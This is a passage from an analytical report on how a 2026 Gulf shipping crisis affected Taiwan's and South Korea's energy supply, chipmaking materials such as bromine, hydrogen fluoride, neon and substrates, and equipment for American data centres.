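If Taiwan lost only its Qatari gas, exempting TSMC from power cuts would only slightly increase the cuts for other customers. If Taiwan replaced none of that gas, it would lose about 16% of its electricity, so an equal cut would take 16% from each customer. Exempting TSMC, which uses 8% to 9% of Taiwan's electricity, would raise the cut for everyone else to about 17.5%. If all LNG deliveries stopped, everyone else would lose more than half their power once stocks ran out. That would include TSMC's suppliers, such as the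 plants that separate nitrogen from air for its fabs.

### What a power cut does to a fab

Chip plants need continuous power for vacuum pumps, clean-air systems, cooling and ultrapure water. If these stop, temperatures drift, particles settle on wafers and gases stay in the machines. A wafer halfway through hundreds of processing steps may be ruined, and the plant would have to start again with a blank one.

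New fabs have uninterruptible power supplies, which keep sensitive equipment running through a brief power cut, according to *TSMC 日 구마모토 강진 여파…삼성·SK 공급망도 촉각*, an article on the Korean news site iNews24 (권 and 황, 2026). Backup generators can keep safety systems on for longer. But TSMC can't run on diesel generators through a long shortage, because it uses about 2.9 gigawatts on average (25,000 GWh ÷ 8,760 hours), as much as three large nuclear reactors produce.

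Restarting a fab takes far longer than restoring its power. In June 2019, a 13-minute power cut stopped memory plants run by Toshiba Memory and Western Digital in Yokkaichi, Japan, and the plants took about a month to recover fully. Samsung's Texas fab took roughly six weeks to return to normal after the 2021 storm, even though it had some warning before it shut down.

An earthquake on 28 July 2026 gave another example, unrelated to fuel, when it stopped TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan. Chen (2026), in *TSMC*, reported that the fab's utilities were working normally by the next day but staff were still inspecting and calibrating machines. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026) reported that the fab was fully back to normal by 4 August. 권 and 황 add that a wafer usually takes four to five months to become a finished product, so it may take some time to learn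 how many of a fab's chips still work.

These recovery times make rolling blackouts a poor way to ration power to fabs. Losing power for an hour every day could stop almost all production. A fab could cope better with a steady cut announced in advance, because it could turn off some production lines and keep the others running.

### How Taiwan replaced its Qatari gas in 2026

In early March, Taipower said Taiwan had secured only enough LNG to last until the end of the month, according to Argus' *Taiwan builds coal stocks to buffer LNG shortfall* (2026). By mid-March, the government had found replacements for 22 Qatari shipments due in March and April. In May, it said it had enough gas to last through September and that there had been no power shortages since the war began.

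CPC, Taiwan's state oil and gas company, became the busiest spot buyer in Northeast Asia, according to S&P Global (2026). One trader estimated that it needed about seven cargoes a month to replace Qatar's, and another estimated that it was buying one or two a week. Sellers also redirected cargoes to Taiwan, including some that had been bound for Japan and South Korea, Simorre reports.

Taiwan received 1.81 million tonnes of Qatari LNG in the first quarter and none in April or May. The last prewar cargoes arrived around mid-March, so by the end of May Taiwan had gone two and a half months without Qatari LNG, a shortfall of about 1.8 million tonnes at the earlier pace. American deliveries from March to May were 0.89 million tonnes higher than a year before. Canada supplied another 0.36 million tonnes from February to May, and Cameroon 0.07 million in April. Together these would cover up to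 about three-quarters of the shortfall. Taiwan probably made up the rest with LNG from Australia and other suppliers, or by burning more coal.

Other large buyers were less short of gas than Taiwan, which left more cargoes for CPC to buy. S&P Global reports that Chinese buyers had enough pipeline gas and that Japanese utilities could use nuclear power.

Even so, the Northeast Asian spot price rose from $10–11 per million British thermal units in late February to over $25 in early March, then ranged from the high teens to the low twenties through May. CPC raised the price of gas for power plants by almost 42% in April. In August, Taipower expected its fuel costs for 2026 to rise by over NT$120 billion ($3.8 billion), according to Focus Taiwan's *Fuel costs estimated to increase over NT$120 billion in 2026* (2026).

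Based on its consumption, TSMC's share of that increase would be about NT$10 billion, or roughly a tenth of its 2024 power bill. But the government hasn't passed the increase on. *Taiwan delays 2026 power rate decision as war drives fuel costs higher* (Liu, 2026) reports that the existing tariff will stay through December and that the ministry would seek NT$71.1 billion in state funding. Taxpayers are therefore covering some of TSMC's fuel costs, even though TSMC could easily pay them. Simorre warns that the losses also leave CPC and Taipower less money for storage and grid improvements.

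Power was cheap, so customers had little reason to use less of it. According to CSIS, Taiwan had not asked people to save energy by late April, unlike other Asian economies. The government turned to coal instead. Kung called backup coal plants a "last resort" on 5 March, Focus Taiwan (2026) reported, but by early April the government had asked the Mailiao coal plant to increase output temporarily.

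Taiwan brought forward its winter fuel planning in July after fighting spread to the Red Sea, though supply was still stable (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*). In June, CPC had hoped that Qatari cargoes would return from early September, but that depended on a truce that collapsed in July.

### South Korea's smaller gap

South Korea imported 1.7 million tonnes of Qatari LNG from January through September, compared with nearly 7 million in all of 2025, according to Yonhap's *S. Korea asks Qatar to prioritize LNG supplies once production, shipping normalize* (2026). That is about three months' worth at the 2025 pace, so Qatar probably delivered very little after March. The nine-month shortfall was around 3.5 million tonnes, or 10% of what South Korea would normally import from all suppliers in that time.

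Qatar filled part of the gap itself by buying American LNG on the spot market to keep supplying Asian customers, including South Korea, according to *카타르, 불가항력 선언했지만 고객에 신뢰 지키려 미 LNG 구매해 제공* (장, 2026), which cites Reuters. South Korea also bought summer cargoes directly from sellers.

In March, South Korea's government said that other sources were available and that there were no problems with gas supply, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. By October, high spot prices had led it to plan for more coal power in winter, according to Baystreet.ca's *South Korea Turns Back to Coal as LNG Crisis Deepens*. The Russian agency ПРАЙМ's *Южная Корея планирует увеличить использование угля и АЭС зимой* (2026) adds that it also planned to use more nuclear power. On 23 November, the country's industry minister asked Qatar to give South Korea priority once production and shipping returned to normal.

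### Would more storage help?

CSIS reports that CPC and Taipower are working to triple Taiwan's LNG terminal and storage capacity. The legal minimum stock will rise to 14 days in 2027. If all deliveries stopped, the increase would give Taiwan only three extra days. If a third of them stopped, the stock would last about 42 days instead of 33.

Those nine days could matter because of where the replacement gas comes from. The table gives rough voyage times to Taiwan at about 17 knots.

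| Origin | Main passages | Days at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | Hormuz, Malacca | 13 |
| Northwestern Australia | Indonesian straits such as Lombok | 7 |
| Western Canada | None before Taiwan's approaches | 13 |
| US Gulf Coast, westward | Panama Canal | 26 |
| US Gulf Coast, eastward | Cape of Good Hope, then Sunda or Malacca | 37 |

With an 11-day stock, an American cargo sent through Panama on the day Qatari shipments stopped could arrive before the tanks were empty, but one sent around Africa would be a few days late. With a 14-day stock, either would arrive in time. In practice, Taiwan would need a wider margin because tanks can't run completely dry and sellers need time to arrange a cargo. Taiwan can also redirect ships already at sea, as it did in March.

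No planned LNG tank farm could hold enough gas to last through a closure as long as the one at Hormuz. Coal is much easier to store, and CSIS puts Taiwan's stock at 40 days, ten more than the law requires.

### More gas from the United States and Australia

Taiwan signed a contract earlier this year for 1.2 million tonnes of American LNG a year through 2050, about a seventh of what Qatar was sending before the war. The energy ministry told Simorre that it wants the United States to supply 15% to 20% of Taiwan's LNG by 2029, while CSIS gives a goal of 25%. Even reaching 25% would raise the American share by only 15 percentage points from 2025, less than half the share Qatar supplied.

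South Korea agreed in October 2025 to buy $100 billion of American energy over four years, mainly LNG. It can hardly reach that total with LNG alone. At $10 per million British thermal units, $25 billion a year would buy about 48 million tonnes, slightly more than South Korea imported from all countries in 2025. Of those imports, 4.4 million tonnes came from the United States.

American gas avoids Hormuz, but it takes two to three times as long as Qatari gas to reach Taiwan, so deliveries need more tankers. The shorter route from the United States also depends on the Panama Canal, which is prone to drought.

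Australian gas has a much shorter route and avoids Hormuz, Malacca and Panama. But CSIS says Australia faces a production shortfall, and Taiwan and South Korea each already get about a third of their LNG there. A cyclone or strike at Australia's export plants would affect both countries at once. Western Canada has a more direct route than the US Gulf Coast, but its exports began only in 2025. CPC has also shown interest in an Alaskan project that is still years from producing.

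LNG from any of these suppliers must still reach Taiwan's terminals, which are on the west coast, facing China, so changing suppliers does little to protect against a blockade.

### Coal now, nuclear from 2028 at the earliest

In an emergency, Taiwan could bring back coal units at the Hsinta power plant with a combined capacity of 2.1 gigawatts. If they ran 85% of the time, they would generate about 16,000 GWh a year, which is 5% of Taiwan's electricity and nearly a third of what Qatari gas provided.

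Maanshan's two reactors, with about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, could generate a similar amount. Taipower submitted its restart plan in March. On 28 November, about 62% of voters supported using nuclear power and ending the policy of phasing it out (World Nuclear News, *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy*, 2026). The vote doesn't authorise a restart. The cabinet says a restart first requires assured safety, a solution for nuclear waste and social consensus (Wu, *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy*, 2026).

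Estimates of the restart date have moved later. In April, industry sources told Simorre that a restart would take from several months to a year and a half. CSIS gives 2028 as the earliest date for Maanshan and around 2030 or later for Kuosheng, another closed plant. Wu estimates two years from now, or late 2028.

CSIS expects the restarted reactors to produce about 3 TWh, which it equates to 10% or less of Taiwan's electricity demand in 2030. CSIS probably meant 30 TWh, since 3 TWh would be only about 1% of demand and the four reactors at the two plants could generate around 30 TWh. It also expects TSMC's share of Taiwan's electricity to rise from 9% to 15% by around 2030. The two reactors at Maanshan could not supply enough to cover that increase.

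## How exposed are chip chemicals, neon and package substrates?

The Hormuz crisis made most chip chemicals more expensive but caused few shortages. Package substrates were scarce in 2026, mainly because demand had outgrown the capacity of the factories that make them and their materials. Neon, about half of which came from Ukraine until 2022, is the best precedent for a chip material losing its main source.

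South Korea's industry ministry said in March that many of the 14 Middle Eastern materials and types of equipment it was reviewing could be bought at home or from other countries, according to Arab News' *Iran crisis could disrupt supply of key chipmaking materials, South Korea warns* (2026). By mid-April the government had assigned 40 officials to monitor supplies and budgeted 869 billion won ($585 million), partly to cover the extra cost of buying elsewhere, bne IntelliNews reported.

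### Bromine

Chemical companies extract bromine from brine and turn it into hydrogen bromide, a gas that fabs use to etch silicon. When a machine shapes a transistor's silicon gate, it has to stop at a film of silicon oxide that can be as thin as 2 nanometres. Camba (2026) writes in *The Bromine Chokepoint* that hydrogen bromide removes silicon 100 times as fast as oxide, while chlorine-based gases remove it only about 30 times as fast. To clear leftover silicon from the wafer, the machine might etch for long enough to remove an extra 60 nanometres of silicon. In that time, hydrogen bromide would remove 0.6 nanometres of the oxide, while a chlorine-based gas would remove about 2 nanometres, the full thickness of the thinnest films.

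South Korea got 97.5% of its imported bromine from Israel in 2025, according to trade association data in TrendForce's *Beyond Helium, 8 Material Risks May Hit Korea’s Chip Supply Chain* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that Nikkei put the share at 90%. But fabs use hydrogen bromide, not raw bromine, and South Korea gets 47.1% of its hydrogen bromide from Japan and 23.5% from the United States.

Japan in turn gets 72.5% of its bromine from Israel. If Japanese makers of hydrogen bromide buy the same mix as other Japanese users, about 34% of South Korea's hydrogen bromide supply depends on Israel through Japan (0.471 × 0.725). Even if all the hydrogen bromide from unnamed countries were also made from Israeli bromine, the total would be 64%, assuming American producers use American bromine.

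Israel and Jordan must produce well below 72% of the world's bromine, the share news reports often give them. That share matches the figures in *Bromine* (Schnebele, 2026), a US Geological Survey summary that puts Israel at 200,000 tonnes and Jordan at 110,000, out of 430,000. But that total excludes the United States, whose output the agency withholds to protect two companies' data. The agency says those companies have a large percentage of world capacity.

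Most bromine from the region leaves through the Mediterranean, according to Everstream's *AI Demand and Geopolitical Disruptions Deepen PCB and Semiconductor Shortages*. War-risk insurance for a seven-day call at an Israeli port rose from 0.2% of a ship's value to between 0.7% and 1%. Camba says this could add $500,000 to a voyage. For a ship carrying 20,000 tonnes of cargo, that would be $25 a tonne, less than 1% of bromine's price of roughly $3,000 a tonne.

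Missiles were the greater danger. They hit two towns within 35 km of the Dead Sea plant where ICL, the main Israeli producer, makes both bromine and hydrogen bromide. Camba argues that nobody could quickly replace the plant, because purifiers elsewhere have committed their output to existing customers. That is a good argument about the hydrogen bromide ICL makes, but at most 29% of South Korea's supply can come directly from Israel. Japanese purifiers would still have their equipment and would only need a new source of bromine. They could bid for it against makers of flame retardants and drilling fluids, who use far more bromine and can less easily afford a high price.

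The plant kept running, and in August ICL (2026) reported that the war had not materially affected its results. Second-quarter sales in its bromine segment were 30% higher than a year earlier, mostly because of higher prices. However, SunSirs' *Bromine Prices Have Surged Dramatically Over the Past Month* reports that ICL had cut its operating rates significantly and that Chinese bromine prices had reached a 12-year high.

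Both accounts could be partly right. ICL says higher volume added $36 million to the segment's second-quarter sales, but lower volume reduced sales by $6 million over the whole first half. Lower volume must therefore have reduced first-quarter sales by about $42 million, or 12% of sales a year earlier. The war covered only the last month of that quarter, so it may not explain the whole drop. Floods in Jordan in January also damaged another large producer.

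### Sulphuric acid

Fabs mix sulphuric acid with hydrogen peroxide to strip leftover photoresist from wafers. Chemical companies also use the acid to make hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans silicon oxide. They react it with fluorspar, a mineral made of calcium fluoride:

CaF₂ + H₂SO₄ → 2HF + CaSO₄

By weight, a tonne of hydrogen fluoride takes about 2.5 tonnes of acid.

Most sulphuric acid is made from sulphur recovered in oil and gas refining. About half of seaborne sulphur normally passes through Hormuz, according to International Energy Agency figures in an article by Vinachem, a Vietnamese chemical company. Almost a third of the world's acid comes from copper, zinc and lead smelters. South Korea's smelters export millions of tonnes a year, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Announcement on the Addition of SMM FOB Korea Sulfuric Acid Price* (2026). This acid is industrial grade,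 so a chemical company must purify it before a fab can use it.

The contract price of Gulf sulphur averaged $722 a tonne in the second quarter, up from $286 a year earlier, ICL reports. China then decided to ban exports of sulphuric acid, according to Asia Business Daily's *It's Not Just Oil That's at Risk*. South Korean companies buy raw hydrogen fluoride from China and purify it for Samsung and SK Hynix. The raw product reaches South Korea without passing through a troubled strait, but its price depends on sulphur that is shipped through one.

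By mid-April, hydrogen fluoride cost up to 130% more than early in the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory makers brace for hydrogen fluoride pricing shock*. Purifiers expected to pass the increase on to chipmakers by early July. TrendForce reports that acid may have risen from about 30% of the production cost to over 50%. If acid rose to half the total while other costs stayed at 70 out of the original 100, the total would be 140, an increase of only 40%. Acid would have to reach about 70% of the total to explain a 130% increase, so sellers were probably also charging more because hydrogen fluoride was scarce.

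### Solvents and carbon dioxide

Photoresist is mostly solvent, and fabs use other solvents to rinse and dry wafers. Many of these solvents come from naphtha, a light liquid that refineries separate from crude oil. Petrochemical plants heat naphtha until its molecules break into smaller ones, including propylene. Chemical companies turn propylene into isopropyl alcohol for drying wafers and PGMEA, the most common photoresist solvent.

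About 35% of South Korea's naphtha normally passes through Hormuz, according to CSIS's *The Impact of the Iran Conflict on South Korea*. The law firm Shin & Kim says the country imports two-thirds of its naphtha and gets 60% of those imports from the Gulf, which implies a share of 40%. The government banned naphtha exports to protect domestic users. In July, higher costs were spreading but there was no direct shortage of chips, according to Chiang's *Naphtha supply risk adds pressure to semiconductor materials* (2026).

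Carbon dioxide did run low. Gas suppliers collect much of their carbon dioxide from refineries and petrochemical plants, and they had less to collect when South Korean refiners cut output because of uncertain crude supplies (Mujtaba, 2026, *CO2 Shortage Threatens Advanced Semiconductor Supply as South Korean Refineries Slash Output*). Fabs use a very pure form of the gas to dry wafers with delicate patterns. Under high pressure and slight heat, it becomes a fluid with no surface tension, so it can remove liquid without pulling tiny structures over.

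South Korean fabs and their gas suppliers normally each hold about two weeks' supply of high-purity CO₂. By the start of July their combined stocks had fallen below a month's supply, but chip production had not been directly affected, according to TechNews' *高純度 CO₂ 韓國庫存水位降至一個月以下，三星、SK 海力士承壓* (2026). Samsung and SK Hynix were buying more CO₂ to rebuild their stocks, according to Wang's *Samsung, SK Hynix step up CO₂ buying as supplies tighten* (2026).

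### Which materials ran short?

Some of the worst shortages had little to do with shipping. An Iranian attack disrupted a plant at Jubail, Saudi Arabia, that by one estimate made 70% of the world's high-purity polyphenylene ether (PPE), an insulating resin for circuit boards. Everstream expects no full recovery before the end of 2026. Two Japanese companies, Kanto Denka Kogyo and Central Glass, stopped making tungsten hexafluoride, the gas fabs use to deposit tungsten wiring, because China had restricted tungsten exports. Demand was also growing and stocks were low, according to *AI chip race sends WF6 prices soaring after Japan supply shock* (Liang, 2026).

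| Material | Link to the Gulf | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bromine | Missile risk to the Israeli plant | More expensive |
| Hydrogen fluoride | Sulphur shipped through Hormuz | Up to 130% more expensive, some scarcity |
| Solvents | Naphtha and crude oil shipped through Hormuz | More expensive |
| High-purity carbon dioxide | Crude oil for South Korean refineries | Low stocks, no reported loss of chip output |
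| PPE resin | Damaged plant in Saudi Arabia | Scarce |
| Tungsten hexafluoride | None | Scarce because of Chinese export controls |
| Glass cloth for substrates | None | Scarce because of demand |

Chipmakers' suppliers absorbed part of the shock by using up their own stocks. In June they were trying to rebuild those stocks and recover their costs from customers (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix suppliers seek war-cost payback after US-Iran shock*). By August, prices were rising for wafers, gases, purified chemicals and packaging materials. Chen (2026), in *Semiconductor material prices surge across silicon wafers, specialty gases and advanced packaging*, attributes the increases to AI demand and Chinese export controls as well as the war. The effects of the three are hard to separate.

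### Neon and the war in Ukraine

Fabs need neon for the ultraviolet lasers that print most of a chip's layers. In the most common advanced type, an electric discharge makes argon and fluorine atoms join briefly, and they give off light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres as they separate. Neon makes up over 95% of the gas in the laser and helps transfer energy to the other gases. Fluorine gradually reacts with the laser's parts and contaminates the mixture, so the laser regularly needs fresh gas. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines make their light from tin instead, but fabs still use the older lasers to print many layers of even the most advanced chips.

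Air contains only 18 parts per million of neon. Steelworks use large plants to separate oxygen from air, and some of these plants also collect crude neon. The Soviet Union built many such plants. After the country broke up, Ukrainian companies bought crude neon from Russian and Ukrainian steelworks and purified it for chipmakers.

The two largest neon purifiers, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, stopped work when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The companies told Reuters that Ingas had made 15,000 to 20,000 cubic metres a month, about three-quarters of it for chips, and that Cryoin had made 10,000 to 15,000. If all of Cryoin's neon went to chipmakers, the two companies supplied them with 230 to 325 tonnes a year. The consultancy TECHCET put chipmakers' annual use at about 540 tonnes, so chipmakers lost 42% to 60% of their supply.

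Neon prices had already risen by up to 500% since December 2021, according to Cryoin. South Korea's average import price reached nearly $3 million a tonne in June 2022, then fell by about 98% within a year. Even if chipmakers had bought all 540 tonnes at the peak price, they would have spent $1.6 billion, under 0.3% of 2022 chip sales.

No major chipmaker reported stopping production for lack of neon. Many had enough for several weeks or months, and they had been preparing for a shortage since 2014, when Russia's seizure of Crimea led to an earlier price spike. Some had approved other suppliers, and laser manufacturers had reduced gas use and introduced recycling.

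New production then replaced much of what Ukraine had supplied. Chinese companies expanded, and the South Korean steelmaker POSCO began collecting neon at its Gwangyang works. By October 2022, SK Hynix was getting 40% of its neon from within South Korea. But in 2026, CTech's *The AI revolution has a supply chain problem* still described neon stocks as low and production capacity as recovering.

The fighting also closed Ukraine's ports, but this probably mattered much less than the loss of the plants. In March 2022, Cryoin couldn't fill orders for 13,000 cubic metres of neon. That much weighs about 12 tonnes, or perhaps 100 tonnes with its steel cylinders, so about five trucks could have carried it to Poland or Romania. But Cryoin had shut its plant to protect its staff, and Ingas was in a besieged city. The steelworks that supplied their crude neon had closed or were in Russia.

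### How a package substrate is built

A package substrate starts with a core made of woven glass cloth, soaked in resin and covered with copper foil on both sides. Machines drill holes through the core and plate them with copper to connect the two sides. The manufacturer then builds up layers of wiring on each side by repeating the same steps:

1. Press on a sheet of insulating film and harden it with heat.
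2. Drill microscopic holes in the film with a laser.
3. Coat the surface and holes with a very thin layer of copper.
4. Cover the copper with a patterned mask and grow thicker wires in the gaps.
5. Remove the mask and the thin copper beneath it.

The film is made mainly of epoxy resin and fine silica powder, and its smooth surface allows very fine wiring. Ajinomoto, a food company, developed the film in the 1990s from its work on amino acid chemistry, and Intel was an early customer.

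Glass cloth keeps the substrate flat. Silicon expands by about 3 millionths of its length for each degree of heating, and ordinary glass by over 5 millionths. A large substrate made with ordinary glass can therefore bend when a machine solders the chip to it, and some connections may crack. T-glass, made mainly by the Japanese company Nittobo, expands about as little as silicon.

Defects add up with each layer. If 98% of substrates survive each layer, 67% survive all 20. At 95% per layer, only 36% do. This favors experienced companies, such as Ibiden and Shinko Electric in Japan and Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus in Taiwan. They also design and test substrates together with chip companies, which makes it slow and risky for customers to switch to newcomers.

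### Factories, not ships, limit substrate supply

Everstream reports that Nittobo makes around 90% of the world's T-glass for circuit boards and substrates and can't keep up with demand. Other companies are trying to expand, but buyers worry about the quality of their glass and whether it will work in existing designs. Delivery times for advanced laminates, the resin and glass sheets used in circuit boards, have reached 20 weeks. A two-week shipping detour would add only 10% to that. Much of the trade in glass, film and substrates also stays within East Asia, far from Hormuz.

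The Gulf crisis made the shortage worse by cutting supplies of epoxy resin and the chemicals used to make it. Reopening the strait would help restore these supplies, but Nittobo would still need more furnaces and looms to make enough T-glass. Suppliers are giving more T-glass to AI chips, which leaves less for the simpler substrates in cars and consumer electronics. AI companies created much of the demand, but they are therefore better protected from the shortage than other buyers.

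### Why a fab can't just switch suppliers

As with helium, a fab has to test, or qualify, each new source of a material. Engineers first check samples for impurities, sometimes at levels below one part in a billion. They then process trial wafers, compare the number of working chips, and test the finished chips for reliability. A common reliability test takes 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The wafer also spends three months in the fab, so one full trial takes about four and a half months even if nothing goes wrong.

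The table gives typical approval times and shelf lives, which vary between products and customers.

| Input | Approval of a new source | Shelf life | Qualified suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neon | Weeks to months | Years | Several |
| Hydrogen bromide | Months | A year or more | Several, including Resonac and Air Liquide |
| Hydrogen fluoride | Months | About a year | Several purifiers, but most raw supply comes from China |
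| Photoresist | Often a year or more | 6 to 12 months, chilled | A few, often only one for a given layer |
| Insulating film | A year or more | Months, frozen | In practice, one |
| T-glass | A year or more | Long, if kept dry | One with about 90% of supply |

Neon is the easiest of these to stockpile. Photoresist and insulating film are much harder because some of a two-year supply would expire before it could be used.

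Approval can go faster in an emergency. In July 2019, Japan began requiring a licence for each shipment of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea, and deliveries almost stopped the next month. The South Korean company Soulbrain expanded its high-purity production within about six months, and Samsung and SK Hynix kept their fabs running. But Soulbrain already knew how to purify hydrogen fluoride, and it could still buy the raw product from China.

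The cost of an input is a poor measure of the damage from losing it. Suppose a $200 substrate goes into an accelerator that sells for $40,000. A company that is 100 substrates short can't finish $4 million worth of accelerators, though the missing substrates would have cost only $20,000.

A second approved supplier helps only if it can produce enough. If a fab buys 70% of a chemical from one company and 30% from another, and the first fails, the second has to deliver more than three times as much as before. To replace Nittobo's T-glass, its competitors would have to increase their combined output tenfold.

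## How exposed is the equipment that powers and houses data centres?

Orders for data-centre equipment wait in factory queues for far longer than the finished equipment spends at sea. The United States imports most of its large transformers, but the usual routes do not pass through the Strait of Hormuz. The 2026 crisis has affected this equipment mainly by raising metal and fuel prices.

### From the power line to the chip

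Long-distance power lines run at up to hundreds of thousands of volts, because a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current and so loses less energy as heat. A large power transformer at the edge of the data centre site lowers the voltage, and smaller distribution transformers lower it again to the few hundred volts that servers use. In a transformer, alternating current in one coil magnetises a steel core, which produces a voltage in a second coil. If the second coil has a tenth as many turns as the first, it produces a tenth of the voltage.

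Switchgear, which is cabinets of switches and circuit breakers, directs power around the site and disconnects a faulty circuit within a fraction of a second. If the grid fails, batteries run the servers for a few minutes while backup generators start. Some sites also have gas turbines, because the grid can't supply enough power or the owner doesn't want to wait for a connection. Almost all the electricity ends up as heat, which air or liquid carries from the chips to chillers or cooling towers.

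| Equipment | Where the United States gets it | Usual route |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | Mainly Mexico, Canada and South Korea | Overland, or across the Pacific and sometimes through Panama |
| Distribution transformers | At least half from American plants, the rest mainly from Mexico, Canada and Taiwan | Overland or across the Pacific |
| Switchgear | American plants, Mexico, Europe and Asia | Overland, Atlantic or Pacific |
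| Batteries | Mainly China, South Korea and Japan | Pacific |
| Gas turbines | American plants, Germany and Japan | Overland, Atlantic or Pacific |
| Cooling equipment | Largely American and Mexican plants | Mostly overland |

Imports meet about 80% of American demand for large power transformers and 50% of demand for distribution transformers, according to *Transformer troubles* by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie. RMI's *Solving the Gridlock* gives the same shares for 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* gives a lower import share for distribution transformers, 25% to 30%, perhaps because it uses older figures.

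Mexico supplied 34% of American transformer imports by value in the year to July 2026, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026). These transformers do not travel by sea. Transformers Magazine (2026) reports that South Korea exported a record $1.3 billion of large transformers in 2025, including $738 million to the United States.

American imports of high-power transformers from China rose from under 1,500 in 2022 to over 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*. Most of these must be much smaller than the $5 million, 250-tonne transformer in the earlier example. At that price, 8,000 would cost $40 billion, but Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment* puts all imports affected by the order at just over $22 billion since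 the start of 2025.

That order, which President Trump signed on 26 August, may cut off more equipment than any closed sea passage has. It prohibits new purchases of certain foreign grid equipment and covers battery storage and some backup power units, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. Wood Mackenzie expects data centres to bear most of the impact, because utilities already avoided Chinese transformers while data centre developers bought them to shorten their wait. The Energy Department has until 24 December to publish rules specifying which equipment and countries the order covers.

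Of this equipment, batteries depend most on Pacific shipping. Tom's Hardware reports that China supplies over 40% of American battery imports. The Atlantic Council ranks China third among suppliers of complete storage systems in the first half of 2026, behind South Korea and Japan. Ships from all three countries can reach California without using any of the five passages described earlier, although a conflict around Taiwan could disrupt them.

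### Moving a 250-tonne transformer

Most switchgear, batteries and cooling units fit in containers or on ordinary trucks, but a large transformer doesn't. Before shipping, the manufacturer drains its oil, removes the parts that stick out and fills the tank with dry air or nitrogen to keep moisture out. The tank can still weigh several times what a container crane can lift.

A heavy-lift ship can load a transformer with its own cranes, two of which can together lift several hundred tonnes. Alternatively, a tractor can pull the transformer onto a roll-on/roll-off ship on a trailer with dozens of wheels. The arrival port needs a quay strong enough for the load and a suitable rail line, road or barge berth. On land, the heaviest units may need a Schnabel car, a railcar in two halves with the cargo suspended between them. The US Energy Department counted only about 30 of these in North America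 in the early 2010s.

A closure can delay a transformer for longer than a container because fewer ships and ports are suitable. In March 2024, a ship brought down the Key Bridge in Baltimore, a major port for heavy rolling cargo, and the collapse blocked the port's main channel for 11 weeks. Importers could use other ports, but each new route for a heavy transformer requires permits and checks on bridges along the way. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report by an advisory council to the US government, treats production in Canada and Mexico as less risky than production overseas, partly for such reasons.

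A transformer lost or badly damaged at sea would also be very hard to replace. Manufacturers make only about 1.3 large transformers per design, according to Energy Department slides by Pereira (2026), so the buyer could rarely find an identical one and might have to rejoin the manufacturing queue.

### Years in the queue, weeks at sea

If a transformer takes three years to build and a detour adds two weeks, the detour accounts for 1.3% of the wait (2 ÷ 158 weeks). The table shows the same calculation for average waits. The transformer figures are from Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026), which cites a Wood Mackenzie survey, and the switchgear figure is from Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025).

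| Equipment | Average wait | Detour's share if it adds two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers that connect power plants to the grid | 144 weeks | 1.4% |
| Other large power transformers | 128 weeks | 1.5% |
| Switchgear | 44 weeks | 4.3% |

The long waits began before the war. American demand for large power transformers grew by 116% between 2019 and 2025, and demand for those that connect power plants to the grid grew by 274%. *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026) adds that prices rose by about 80% in five years and that the mills making the special steel for transformer cores are at capacity.

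One missing component can also stop a large transformer from leaving the factory. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports waits of three to five years for a type of bushing, an insulated part that carries current into the tank. New factories take two to three years to build. Hitachi Energy announced one for Virginia in September 2025, and it will probably not open until 2028.

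Wood Mackenzie estimated the American shortage of power transformers at 30% in its earlier analysis and 15% for 2026. If the two estimates are comparable, the shortage eased despite the war, but it could worsen again. Trapnell (2026) reports in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* that researchers at Johns Hopkins University forecast acute shortages of grid equipment by 2030.

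### When two weeks matter

Even a short delay at sea can hold up an otherwise finished site. The 100-megawatt data centre in the earlier example would lose about $47 million in rent over two weeks without its transformer, more than nine times the transformer's price.

Whether a shipping detour delays a data centre's opening depends largely on when the developer orders the transformer. A data centre takes roughly two years to build, while a large transformer takes 128 weeks. If the developer orders the transformer when construction starts, it arrives 24 weeks after the building is ready, and a detour that adds two weeks at sea delays the opening by two weeks. If the developer orders it a year earlier, it arrives 28 weeks before the building is ready, and the same detour doesn't delay the opening.

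Large developers increasingly order early. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that they buy transformers and switchgear well before construction and pay deposits to hold a place in the queue. Chevron ordered seven gas turbines about two years before signing the contract to supply Microsoft with electricity from them, according to Global Data Center Hub. Smaller developers have less money to pay in advance, so they are more likely to have to wait for equipment to arrive by sea.

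DataOne, the developer of a New Jersey site for the data centre company Nebius, had an ambitious plan to deliver the first 50 megawatts in four months, but late deliveries from a few suppliers added two months. In mid-December 2025, satellite images showed workers still installing the chillers for the second half of the building. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the project took 10 to 11 months in all, which is still very fast. They don't attribute any of the delay to shipping, but a chiller held up at a port would have the same effect as one that left the factory late.

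### Aluminium, copper and diesel

Data centres use aluminium in power cables, cooling equipment and building frames. The Middle East has about 9% of the world's aluminium smelting capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *The ongoing Strait of Hormuz blockage*, and some smelters there shut early in the war. They are slow to restart because the molten material inside solidifies when the power goes off.

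By late June, aluminium cost 20% to 30% more than a year earlier, according to *AI & Data Centers* (2026) by The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy. Most of that increase came before the war, since the price had already risen about 20%, from about $2,500 a tonne in June 2025 to over $3,000 in early January 2026.

The war's effect was clearer for specialised products. Bloomberg reported on 14 July, according to a Chinese summary by Wallstreetcn, that the premium for certain aluminium ingots had fallen after the June truce but was still well above its prewar level. More production elsewhere had eased the shortage of ordinary aluminium.

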